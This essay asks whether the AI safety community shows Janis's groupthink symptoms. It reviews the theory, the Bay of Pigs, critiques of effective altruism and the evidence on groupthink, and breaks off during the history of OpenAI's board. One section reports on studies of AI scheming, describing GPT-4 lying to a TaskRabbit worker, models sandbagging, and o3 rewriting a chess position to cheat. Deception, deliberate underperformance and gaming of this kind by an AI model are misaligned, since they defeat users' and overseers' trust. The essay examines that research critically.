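# Does the AI safety community show Janis's symptoms of groupthink?

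## What is groupthink, and who says the AI safety community has it?

Groupthink is a failure of judgment in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis described it in a magazine article in 1971 and in a book the following year, after studying how American leaders had talked themselves into military disasters. In recent years several critics, some of them members of the AI safety community, have accused that community of groupthink or something close to it. The community includes the researchers, funders, company safety staff and forum writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI.

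William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in *Fortune* magazine in 1952, before Janis developed his theory. Whyte used it for what he called "rationalized conformity", the conviction that a group's values are right as well as convenient. Janis did not cite Whyte. He coined the word again, modeling it on "doublethink" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and meant it to sound unpleasant.

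### Janis's theory

Janis's interest began when he read a memoir by Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and adviser to President Kennedy. EBSCO quotes him recalling that he wondered how "bright, shrewd men" could have fallen for a plan as poor as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In *Groupthink*, Janis ruled out stupidity, since the men involved were among the most gifted ever to serve in an American government. He also thought that examining each man's moods and prejudices wasn't enough. After going through hundreds of documents on the Bay of Pigs, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam, he concluded that the problem was how the members of these groups affected one another.

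Janis defined groupthink as how people think when concurrence-seeking, or striving for agreement, "becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that they no longer appraise the alternatives realistically. He thought the danger was greater in policy-making groups whose members were friendlier and more loyal.

In groupthink, members mostly suppress doubt unintentionally. They have internalized the group's norms, so each feels an inner compulsion to avoid disunity and comes to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound. Janis distinguished this from staying silent for fear of punishment. He attributed groupthink to stress. People who share responsibility for a grave decision need to maintain their self-esteem and calm, and they do so by reassuring one another.

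Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. In the 1982 edition of his book, he sorted them into three types, and *Groupthink theory*, a later summary of the model, uses the same division.

Overestimating the group:

- Illusion of invulnerability: shared overconfidence in the group's power or judgment, which encourages excessive risks.
- Belief in the group's inherent morality: members take their own goodness for granted and ignore the ethical consequences of what they decide.

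Closed-mindedness:

- Collective rationalization: members explain warnings away together, so that nobody need reconsider the chosen course.
- Stereotypes of outsiders: members regard opponents as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to matter.

Pressure toward uniformity:

- Self-censorship: members keep quiet about their doubts and play them down even to themselves.
- Illusion of unanimity: members believe falsely that everyone agrees, often because they read silence as consent.
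- Direct pressure on dissenters: colleagues lean on anyone who questions the group's shared beliefs.
- Mindguards: members take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information or dissent from the group.

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993), a review of two decades of research, lays out the causal chain that Janis proposed. The group must be at least moderately cohesive, but cohesion alone is not enough. Groupthink becomes likely when the organisation also has structural faults: the group is insulated from outsiders, its leader has no tradition of impartiality, no norms require it to work methodically, and its members share a social background and an ideology. Stress adds to the danger. It may come from an outside threat to which nobody hopes to find a better answer than the leader's, or from within, when recent failures, a very hard task or the lack of any morally right option have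 lowered the members' confidence.

Janis expected these symptoms to lead to seven defects in decision-making. The group does not fully survey its alternatives or its objectives. It fails to re-examine its preferred choice or the ones it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, gives more weight to information that supports its plan, and prepares no fallback. Janis thought such a group was unlikely to succeed, though it still could. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, maintains that research has given the model almost no support.

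### The Bay of Pigs

According to the CIA's *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*, the agency recruited 1,400 Cuban exiles to land in Cuba and start an uprising against Fidel Castro. Exile pilots were supposed to destroy his air force first, in two strikes. Kennedy insisted on hiding the American role, and about a month before the landing he had the planners give up Trinidad, an anti-Castro town near mountains where the exiles could escape. They chose the Bay of Pigs instead, which was surrounded by Cuba's largest swamp and 50 miles from those mountains. The first strike, on 15 April 1961, exposed the cover story, and Kennedy called off the second. When the exiles landed on 17 April, Castro's surviving planes attacked them and their ships. The invasion collapsed within days, and more than three quarters of the brigade ended up in Cuban prisons.

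Janis saw an illusion of invulnerability in the advisers' belief that they could keep the American role secret, which they held even after the first leaks. Their stereotype of the enemy led them to assume, wrongly, that obsolete B-26 bombers could knock out Castro's air force, that his army could not dislodge a small brigade from the beach, and that he was not clever enough to put down an uprising. The CIA account supports Janis on the last point, describing how Castro responded to the first strike by rounding up thousands of potential dissidents.

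The members' belief in the group's morality showed in what they left unsaid. Kennedy invited Senator J. William Fulbright to state his misgivings to the group, heard him out, and moved to another item without asking for reactions. Schlesinger had objected strongly in a memorandum to Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, but at the meetings he censored himself and raised only "a few timid questions". Kennedy let the CIA representatives rebut every doubt immediately. When he asked the members for their votes at the most crucial meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger, the only man there who he knew had serious misgivings.

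Schlesinger remembered an atmosphere of "assumed consensus", but Kennedy, Rusk and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, held widely different assumptions about the plan. Mindguards helped to hide these differences. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind. Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group. Janis took his example of collective rationalization from the Vietnam War instead. Some of President Johnson's policy-makers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring the enemy to talks. When someone asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was that another four weeks would.

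Janis conceded that faulty intelligence deserved much of the blame for the failure at the Bay of Pigs. The CIA's account gives great weight to the cancelled air strike, which is unsurprising because the agency planned the operation. Janis replied that none of the advisers even questioned the planners about their assumptions. For his account of the meetings, he relied heavily on Schlesinger, who wrote after the disaster and had to explain why he had stayed silent himself.

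### The AI safety community

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent harm from AI systems through technical controls, organisational processes and governance standards. It uses "AI alignment" more narrowly, for the technical problem of keeping very capable systems acceptably close to human values even under worst-case conditions. The accusations of groupthink concern the people who fear catastrophe from such systems, especially the community that grew up around alignment.

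*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the AI safety community to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years earlier. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the subject into universities, but until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Researchers who took the risk seriously built their own institutions.

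Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. It began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and now counts the risk that AI will destroy or permanently cripple humanity among its main concerns. Many members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, so such a catastrophe matters enormously to them. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving, has strong ties to the movement and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Transformer, which disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, reported that the organization had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and the time of the article.

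A young researcher can train, find a grant and publish without leaving the community. MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train alignment researchers, get money from a small group of donors close to effective altruism. AI companies and non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research offer jobs. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, or on its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, which admits writers only once existing members trust them, even if they work on alignment for a living.

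The history of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), shows how the parts of the community connect. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. When Transformer described him, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it has also hired from Coefficient Giving. Many of these people live in Berkeley, San Francisco or London, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners.

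Several of Janis's antecedents of groupthink are easy to recognise in the AI safety community: cohesion, insulation, like-minded members and the stress of a great threat. In his theory, these conditions make groupthink more likely but are not symptoms of it. The community is also growing, as applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. However, the newcomers enter through programmes that the same donors support.

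### Charges against effective altruism

The earlier accusations are about effective altruism as a whole, which still includes many people who work on global health or animal welfare. They are relevant to AI safety because the movement supplies so much of the field's money and staff, but a particular laboratory or research group may not share any fault the movement has.

In a 2020 essay, Carla Zoe Cremer drew on five years' experience inside the movement to criticise "value-alignment", a term that members applied to one another rather than to machines. She could find no clear definition of it in the leading organisations' writings, and inferred that it meant fundamental agreement on values, methods, priorities and even diet. People who agree this much work together efficiently because they have less to argue about. But she objected that they also share blind spots, so the movement is bound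 to make mistakes and loses its means of noticing them.

Cremer thought three traits made the problem worse over time. The first was homogeneity. Members of the movement were mostly young, white, male and highly educated. In a 2019 survey, 81 percent of them favoured consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that judge acts by their results, compared with 23 percent of professional philosophers. Cremer allowed that the members might be right. If not, she suggested, their views must have converged through selection, shared reading or "group think". Selection seems the most likely explanation, since a movement devoted to maximising good results will attract people who already judge acts by their results.

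The other two traits Cremer described were hierarchy and a reverence for intelligence, which she argued work together. Central institutions hand out grants, jobs and advice, and their staff move from one to another. Members defer to a handful of leaders they consider exceptionally clever. A member who is puzzled by a leader's decision may disagree with it or may have failed to understand it, and risks looking slow by speaking up. Members welcome small criticisms as a sign of critical thinking, but see someone who criticises a basic belief as a person who "doesn't get it". Cremer wrote that AI safety had the most prestige because members considered it the hardest problem, and so the one for the most intelligent people.

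This comes close to what Janis described, because the member keeps quiet out of doubt about his own ability. Cremer called her account a set of observed tendencies, did not know how often they occurred, and asked for more data. She cited members' gushing questions to the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the movement, as evidence of reverence. A reader who shared her worry replied that such pleasantries were normal in a public question session.

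About ten members criticized the movement more broadly in 2023 in *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous essay of more than 20,000 words. They wrote most of it before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to the movement. Most of them worked on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and drew most of their examples from that work, so their criticisms apply to AI safety more directly than Cremer's do. They described an orthodoxy that went well beyond doing good and included longtermism, utilitarianism, attaching numerical probabilities to beliefs, and a preference for technical solutions. They said "value-aligned" had come to mean loyal to this orthodoxy.

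In their list of the movement's failings, they wrote that it "is susceptible to groupthink". They said members welcomed "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate some intervention 12 percent higher, but resisted "deep" ones that attacked a basic assumption or a prominent person. They gave one structural cause that anyone could check. On the movement's main forum, votes from established users counted for more, up to 16 times as much, and comments with low scores were hidden. A comment could therefore show a score of minus five even if 13 of 15 voters had approved of it.

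Money was the other cause. *Doing EA Better* describes Open Philanthropy's role in funding many areas of existential-risk work as "almost hegemonic", and its contributors stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and future grants. The leading funders had said they valued pluralism, and the contributors thought they were sincere but did not think it safe to rely on the promise. Anonymity makes their personal experiences hard to verify, and not all ten agreed with every point. If their account is accurate, it describes something other than groupthink in Janis's strict sense. People who privately disagree but keep quiet for the sake of a grant have not internalized the group's norms. They are responding to a threat of punishment, which Janis treated as a different process, although the silence may look the same from outside.

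### Charges against AI safety research

Accusations against AI safety research itself followed in 2025, and the researcher Richard Ngo made a further critique in 2026. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers did not intend. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so they were part of AI safety in the broad sense, but they wrote about the researchers who study scheming as a separate community.

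They compared the scheming studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, which seemed to succeed at first. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and the gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. Some of the researchers raised the animals like children, hoped for fame, and recorded the most impressive examples without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who was also enthusiastic at first, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of jumbled, repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the research disappeared after Terrace published his findings.

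Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the scheming literature: reliance on anecdote, missing hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory and exaggerated interpretation. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test that screens out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the experimenters had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the result could mean only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues found other claims better supported. The claim that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess seemed warranted to them, because the model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of its games.

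Summerfield and colleagues used the word "groupthink" in a passage on motivated reasoning. They argued that most safety researchers sincerely fear powerful AI and may therefore read too much into signs of rogue behaviour. A small set of overlapping authors from one tight-knit community had written most of the papers, and from this Summerfield and colleagues inferred an "ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". They did not claim to have observed it. They documented weak methods in particular studies as of July 2025, and haste or a wish for attention could have produced the same faults. They also stressed that they wanted better evidence because they took the risks seriously. By their account, it was one of the ape-language researchers who corrected the others.

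Transformer argued more generally that when funders and researchers share a few buildings in a few cities, they form a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth" and a handful of ideas can take over the agenda. Its main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, an insider who directs the Center for AI Safety, had called the recent surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of the leaders of Anthropic, an AI company, and of grantmakers close to them. Academics who study language processing complained that the newcomers ignored the established conferences and rediscovered old methods. However, Google DeepMind announced in the week of the article that it was pulling back from some of this work, so at least one large group could change its mind.

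Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, and reported in 2023 that one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That answer describes insulation. Transformer acknowledged that the researchers also had practical reasons. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, a long time in this field, and overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Computer scientists of all kinds now post their papers before review.

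A small pilot study by Navaie gives some support to the complaint about scrutiny. None of the ten alignment papers he examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their remaining risks or limitations, which fits poorly with the idea that the researchers ignore doubts. Navaie coded the papers alone and cautioned that a pilot this small is only indicative. It also covered only alignment papers, so it cannot show whether other AI researchers do better.

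Researchers inside AI companies face a different kind of pressure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed papers for unflattering implications before publication. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This pressure comes from an employer protecting its business, and it favours optimism about AI, whereas the bias Summerfield and colleagues feared would lead researchers to exaggerate the danger.

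## How can the charge be tested?

Whether the AI safety community suffers from groupthink depends partly on how much evidence the diagnosis requires, and Janis required a lot. In a passage from his 1989 book *Crucial Decisions*, quoted by Aldag and Fuller, he says that an investigator has to find practically all the symptoms, not just "a few of the eight telltale symptoms", along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and the defects in decision-making that result from it. The Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example, gives an idea of what "practically all" means. According to Esser's 1998 review of the research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis found all seven defects and seven of the eight symptoms among President Nixon's advisers, the exception being belief in the group's morality.

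The critics of effective altruism and AI safety have not tried to meet this standard. They used "groupthink" as most people do, for a group that agrees too easily. Aldag and Fuller call this usage the weak interpretation, under which any subset of the symptoms is enough to count as groupthink. They object that people in most groups believe their decision is right and feel some pressure to agree, so an investigator who accepts those two signs as proof will find groupthink nearly everywhere. They think self-censorship and mindguards better distinguish groupthink from ordinary group life.

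### The historical cases

Writers took up Janis's theory much faster than researchers tested it. Aldag and Fuller found more than 700 citations of his work between January 1989 and June 1992. But Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in a quarter of a century. They attributed the shortage to the large number of variables and to Janis's ambiguous definitions, which left researchers to decide what to measure.

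Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues made the most thorough check of Janis's history in *Assessing political group dynamics* (1992). They took his seven main cases, five disasters that he blamed on groupthink and two successes, and added three that he had named as likely candidates for groupthink. They described each case using a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements by how well they describe a group. Esser explains that they coded each case from the point of view of people who had written books or articles about it. They then compared these descriptions with an ideal profile of groupthink, and with profiles of careful decision-making and of other kinds of failure.

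The profiles agreed with Janis in all seven of his cases. The groupthink profile also fitted Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany. It did not fit President Ford's advisers, who sent troops to rescue the crew of the captured ship *Mayaguez*, or President Carter's, who approved the failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly each stage of Janis's causal chain was linked to the next. They found strong links from faults in a group's structure and procedures to the striving for agreement, from that striving to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to the defects. The links from cohesion and stress were weak, and the researchers suggested a simpler theory without either.

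This is probably the best evidence in the theory's favour. However, the people who wrote the source books knew how each case had ended, and some may have known Janis's explanation of it. Janis had also built the theory from most of these cases, so a good fit is less surprising than it would be in new ones.

Smith examined the hostage rescue decision in 1984 and reported all eight symptoms, without looking at the antecedents or the defects. Esser trusts the later verdict more because Smith's analysis was more casual. Someone who looks for the symptoms one at a time in a decision that ended badly can apparently find all eight, even when a systematic comparison finds a poor match.

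Hensley and Griffin took more care in their 1986 study of the trustees of Kent State University, who had decided to build a gymnasium annex on the site of an informal memorial to the 1970 campus shootings. Hensley and Griffin required at least two examples of each symptom and counted each example towards only one. They drew on many sources and threw out evidence if another source questioned its validity. They still found seven of the eight symptoms, all seven antecedents and four of the seven defects.

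Janis distinguished members who come to believe in a plan from members who merely go along with it, but McCauley's 1989 reanalysis found the second kind in some of Janis's groupthink cases. McCauley split the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions and classed the first, a hasty agreement that some military response was necessary, as groupthink, which brought the total to six groupthink decisions. In two of the six, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, he found that members had complied in public without being persuaded in private. People who keep quiet to protect their careers, as the contributors to *Doing EA Better* feared they had to, may therefore be closer to Janis's leading example than his definition implies. McCauley also noted that all the groups were cohesive and under threat, including the two that decided well, so neither condition could distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

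### The experiments

In laboratory studies, researchers usually put students into small groups, gave them a problem and varied one or two of Janis's conditions. In 1977, Flowers asked groups to decide what a school should do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers had trained some leaders to invite ideas and others to press for their own. The groups whose leaders invited ideas proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but friendship made no difference.

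Studies of cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition, also gave his theory little support. Leana found in 1985 that members of cohesive groups held back *less* information than members of non-cohesive groups. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Esser notes that their data did suggest worse decisions in large groups held together by personal attraction rather than commitment to the task. Many AI safety researchers are friends or housemates and are also strongly committed to the task, so it is hard to say whether this finding applies to them.

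A few results were more favorable to Janis. In a 1992 experiment, Turner and colleagues warned some groups of students that a videotape of their group would be shown in training classes if it performed poorly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted, and did better when they had an excuse ready for failure. But groups with neither cohesion nor a threat also did badly. Janis's claim about directive leadership has the most consistent support. Several researchers found that groups with forceful leaders discussed fewer facts or options. Aldag and Fuller reply that this is nearly true by definition, because a leader who promotes one view and discourages discussion of others will leave the group with fewer options.

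*A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model* (Park, 2000) is the fullest test of Janis's model. Park formed 64 groups of four people, videotaped their discussions and measured all 24 variables in the model. The data supported two of the 23 predicted relationships. Aldag reports that seven others were statistically significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so two successes are not much better than chance, while seven reversals are much harder to explain that way.

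Park's results are strong evidence against the idea that Janis found a general law of group behaviour. They are weaker evidence against his account of the Bay of Pigs, because four people whom a researcher has just brought together to role-play an invented scenario have no shared history and little to lose.

The symptoms are also hard to measure, especially from outside the AI safety community, because most are private beliefs or things that people do in private. Esser therefore recommends asking members about their own conduct, but the existing questionnaires work badly. The Groupthink Index, a commercial test for managers, has five questions on each symptom. If the five questions measured the same thing, people's answers to them would tend to agree, but the sets scored only between 0.02 and 0.46 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. When Esser analysed which answers went together,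 he found three clusters rather than one for each of Janis's eight symptoms, so the symptoms may not be as distinct as the list suggests.

### The symptoms as a checklist

Aldag and Fuller concluded that the full theory had little support, and they criticised how researchers had gathered the evidence for it, most of which came from studies of disasters. Researchers can't tell whether the symptoms cause bad decisions without checking how often they also come before good ones. Words such as "symptoms" and "victims" also encourage people to see an illness. Aldag and Fuller added that members who seem to have lost the ability to think critically may be acting deliberately, for instance to show loyalty to a coalition or to get something they want.

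Esser read much of the same research and thought it was too early to judthe theory. He and Lindoerfer had earlier proposed treating groupthink as a syndrome, which is easier to identify when more of its elements are present but does not require all of them. Some symptoms may not apply, since a group with no opponent has nobody to stereotype and one with no outside sources of information has less need for a mindguard. Even Aldag, who compares the popular belief in groupthink to the myth that lemmings commit mass suicide, credits Janis with making people more aware of how groups can go wrong. He accepts that Janis's advice may help a new group that faces a very stressful decision.

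The symptoms can therefore be worth looking for even if the theory that connects them is wrong. If the chairman of a grant committee hides a damaging report from his colleagues, they will decide on worse information, whether or not they are close friends. An investigator who discovers this has found one mindguard, but he cannot infer that the members also censor themselves or stereotype their critics, because the experiments give little reason to expect the symptoms to occur together.

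### Small groups and a whole field

Janis studied small groups whose members met, knew one another and had to make a serious decision. Aldag stresses that Janis was writing about "hot" decisions, in which severe threats and often a lack of time make careful thought difficult. AI safety is a field of many organisations that has no common leader and never meets to make decisions.

Some groups within the field do fit. A company board deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive resembles Kennedy's advisers in that it is small, faces high stakes, and may have to act quickly and in secret. A grant committee fits if a handful of people make the choice together, although they are probably under less stress. Executives who decide whether to release a model also fit, as do the few people who draft an open letter. Researchers have applied Janis's ideas to similar bodies outside government, such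 as the Kent State trustees. *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) studied the leaders of seven Fortune 500 companies.

A forum such as LessWrong does not fit Janis's account. Its users have no joint decision to make and no deadline, and many will never meet. Kennedy's advisers could take a colleague's silence for agreement, and the plan went ahead partly for that reason. Silence on a forum is harder to interpret, because someone who says nothing about a post may disagree with it, find it dull or never have seen it. A forum can still discourage dissent, and the weighted votes that *Doing EA Better* criticized may do so, but that is a fault in how the site ranks comments and doesn't require anyone to feel loyal to a small group.

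Critics also need to be careful about combining evidence from different groups. Suppose that one company's board ignored a warning, a funder in another country put pressure on a dissenter, and a blogger caricatured an opponent. Together, these symptoms would not show groupthink in any of the three places. If many organisations made the same mistake at once, separate cases of groupthink would be an odd coincidence, so it would make more sense to look for a connection between them, such as shared staff, shared reading or a shared funder.

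A close community is not necessarily more prone to groupthink. Leana argued that new groups are the vulnerable ones, because their members are unsure of their roles. People with a history of working together may be secure enough to challenge one another. If she was right, friendships among AI safety researchers could make frank criticism easier.

### Other reasons why people agree

Members of the AI safety community may agree because they already agreed when they joined, just as members of a vegetarian society agree about meat without any groupthink. If self-selection explains the agreement, newcomers will hold much the same views as veterans, their views will change little while they stay, and those who stop believing in the danger will tend to leave. If groupthink explains it, some people will arrive with doubts and then suppress them. A survey that followed the same people from their first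 application onwards could help distinguish the two explanations.

Discussion can also make like-minded people more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. Imagine a workshop where everyone starts out thinking that an AI catastrophe is fairly likely. Most of the new arguments they hear will be on that side, so they may leave thinking it very likely. Polarization would shift the group's average opinion after discussion, whereas self-selection alone would not. Neither process requires anyone to hide doubts. Glen Whyte argued in 1989 that polarization, combined with pressure to conform and the way people frame a choice, could account for the disasters Janis studied. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests a related explanation, that a "runaway norm" took hold among both Kennedy's and Nixon's advisers.

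Money can produce public agreement without changing anybody's mind. If a shared financial interest is the cause, people's statements will depend on who pays them. Company staff will tend to downplay the dangers of AI, while researchers whose grants depend on those dangers will tend to exaggerate them. People will also be franker in private or under a pseudonym, and their stated views may change when they change jobs. In a field with one dominant philanthropic funder, this explanation deserves attention whenever grantees keep quiet.

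Another possibility is an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy one another's choices without seeing the evidence behind them. Suppose researchers decide, one after another, whether to join a new research programme. Before any tests, it is as likely to be good as bad. Each researcher runs a private test that gives the right answer two times out of three, and sees what earlier researchers chose but not their test results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, each follows their own test.

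Now suppose that the programme is bad, but the first two researchers happen to get favourable results and join. The third gets an unfavourable result. She can infer from the earlier choices that the first two results were favourable, and hers cancels only one of them. On this evidence, the odds are still two to one that the programme is good, so she joins despite her own result. The fourth researcher realises that she would have joined whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and he joins too. Everyone after him does the same, so two misleading results can lead a hundred researchers to join a bad programme.

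The first two researchers have a one in nine chance (1/3 × 1/3) of both getting the wrong answer and a four in nine chance of both getting the right one. If their results differ, they cancel out and the next two researchers start afresh. So one cascade in five will go the wrong way, no matter how many people join the line. If 101 researchers instead wrote down their test results before seeing anyone else's choice, then took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

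Nobody in this example is under pressure or reasons badly. The cascade is also easy to break. If the third researcher published her unfavourable result, a fourth who got the same result would decline to join. Members of a group with groupthink would be more likely to explain her result away. Hendrycks criticised the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which a cascade would explain at least as well as groupthink would. Google DeepMind's later retreat from some of this work also fits a cascade, because researchers in a cascade can change course when they see new evidence.

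People may also agree because the evidence is good. In that case, outsiders with different friends and funders should move towards the same view when they study the evidence. Members should be able to say what evidence would change their minds, and should change them if it appears. These signs are easier to check for a claim about how a particular model behaves than for a forecast of catastrophe, which nobody can yet compare with the outcome.

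Investigators can easily mistake ordinary agreement for a symptom. Esser and Lindoerfer found 88 statements bearing on groupthink in the official report on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Twice as many supported a diagnosis of groupthink as contradicted it, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. Aldag and Fuller replied that the group may have been settling on a decision as the deadline approached.

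Several of these causes can work together, so evidence of one does not rule out groupthink. A community could attract people who already agree, make them more extreme through discussion and then pay them to stay. But showing groupthink requires evidence that the other causes do not explain. The strongest would be a case in which a member had a relevant doubt or fact and the group did not consider it because colleagues wanted unity.

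### Grading the symptoms

A fair test of any symptom begins with an identifiable group and asks four questions:

- What did the group do?
- What warning did it have at the time?
- Did it answer the warning or dismiss it?
- Does a rival explanation fit the facts as well?

A warning can be a memo, a colleague's objection or an opponent's published argument. A group answers a warning if it gives reasons, looks for more evidence or changes its plan, and this still counts as an answer if it later proves wrong. A group dismisses a warning if it attacks the critic's motives, or if it simply moves on, as Kennedy did after Senator Fulbright spoke.

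Each symptom then receives one of three grades:

- **Present:** good evidence shows the conduct, the group dismissed a specific warning that it had at the time, and no rival explanation fits as well.
- **Partly present:** the conduct occurred, but only some of the accused groups took part, or the group answered some of the warning, or a rival explanation fits about equally well.
- **Not shown:** the evidence is too thin, rests on one disputed account, or concerns something other than the symptom. The group may still have the symptom, since private doubts leave few traces.

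Grading three or four symptoms "present" would be a serious criticism of the groups concerned, but it would not meet Janis's standard for groupthink.

Hindsight is the greatest danger in applying these grades. Aldag and Fuller cite research in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that it had worked badly. But sensible decisions often fail. A funder who backs ten projects, each with a 70 percent chance of success, should expect about three failures, and a critic who examines only those three will probably find that somebody had warned against each one. The critic should also ask how many similar warnings the funder received about the seven that succeeded.

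## Did safety advocates overrate their influence over OpenAI?

The first symptom on Janis's list is the illusion of invulnerability, or shared overconfidence. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is a good test case. From 2017 to 2023, people with close ties to the AI safety community sat on its board. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job five days later.

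### The 2017 grant

Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly on the argument that somebody would build powerful AI anyway and that Google should not be the only one to do so. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a three-year grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

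Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in a public write-up, *OpenAI general support* (2017). A few organisations in industry were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best examples, and it expected such organisations to strongly influence whether safety research flourished and was taken seriously. By working closely with one of them, it could press for more safety research, get to know leading researchers and be ready for events that nobody could predict ten years ahead. It expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money.

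The write-up also contains reservations about OpenAI. OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely when it launched, whereas Open Philanthropy thought secrecy might sometimes be safer. OpenAI's later statements had removed any clear disagreement, but Open Philanthropy expected more to arise because the two organisations had started from different assumptions. It still described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Cremer would criticise the term "value-aligned" three years later.

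Open Philanthropy disclosed some personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind, so at least two of its advisers worked for an organisation it was about to fund. Disclosing the conflict was honest, but it didn't make the advice more independent. Open Philanthropy did talk to other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding.

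Critics objected within weeks. The grant was roughly 3 percent of the about $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, so some people thought Open Philanthropy had got the board seat cheaply. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, probably Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that a newcomer deciding a year later where to work or donate would see the grant, hear no criticism of OpenAI from the other groups that Open Philanthropy funded, and conclude that everyone in AI safety approved of OpenAI. If the money did matter to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he thought increased the danger.

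Readers replied that OpenAI had famous founders and no trouble hiring, so it hardly needed the endorsement. They also pointed out that pledges are not cash, so OpenAI might have had much less than $1 billion to spend. Hoffman answered that in that case his second objection applied.

Supporters of the grant have since argued that OpenAI would have gone ahead without it, probably by turning to investors sooner. That seems likely, since OpenAI had other donors. What Karnofsky achieved on the board is harder to establish. His defenders say he got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but they have given few specifics, and one recalled hearing that confidentiality agreements covered the details.

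### From a non-profit to a company

According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), OpenAI's founders decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract talent and raise large sums. Musk, who had donated $38 million to the non-profit, wanted to control the new entity. The other founders refused, and he left the board in 2018.

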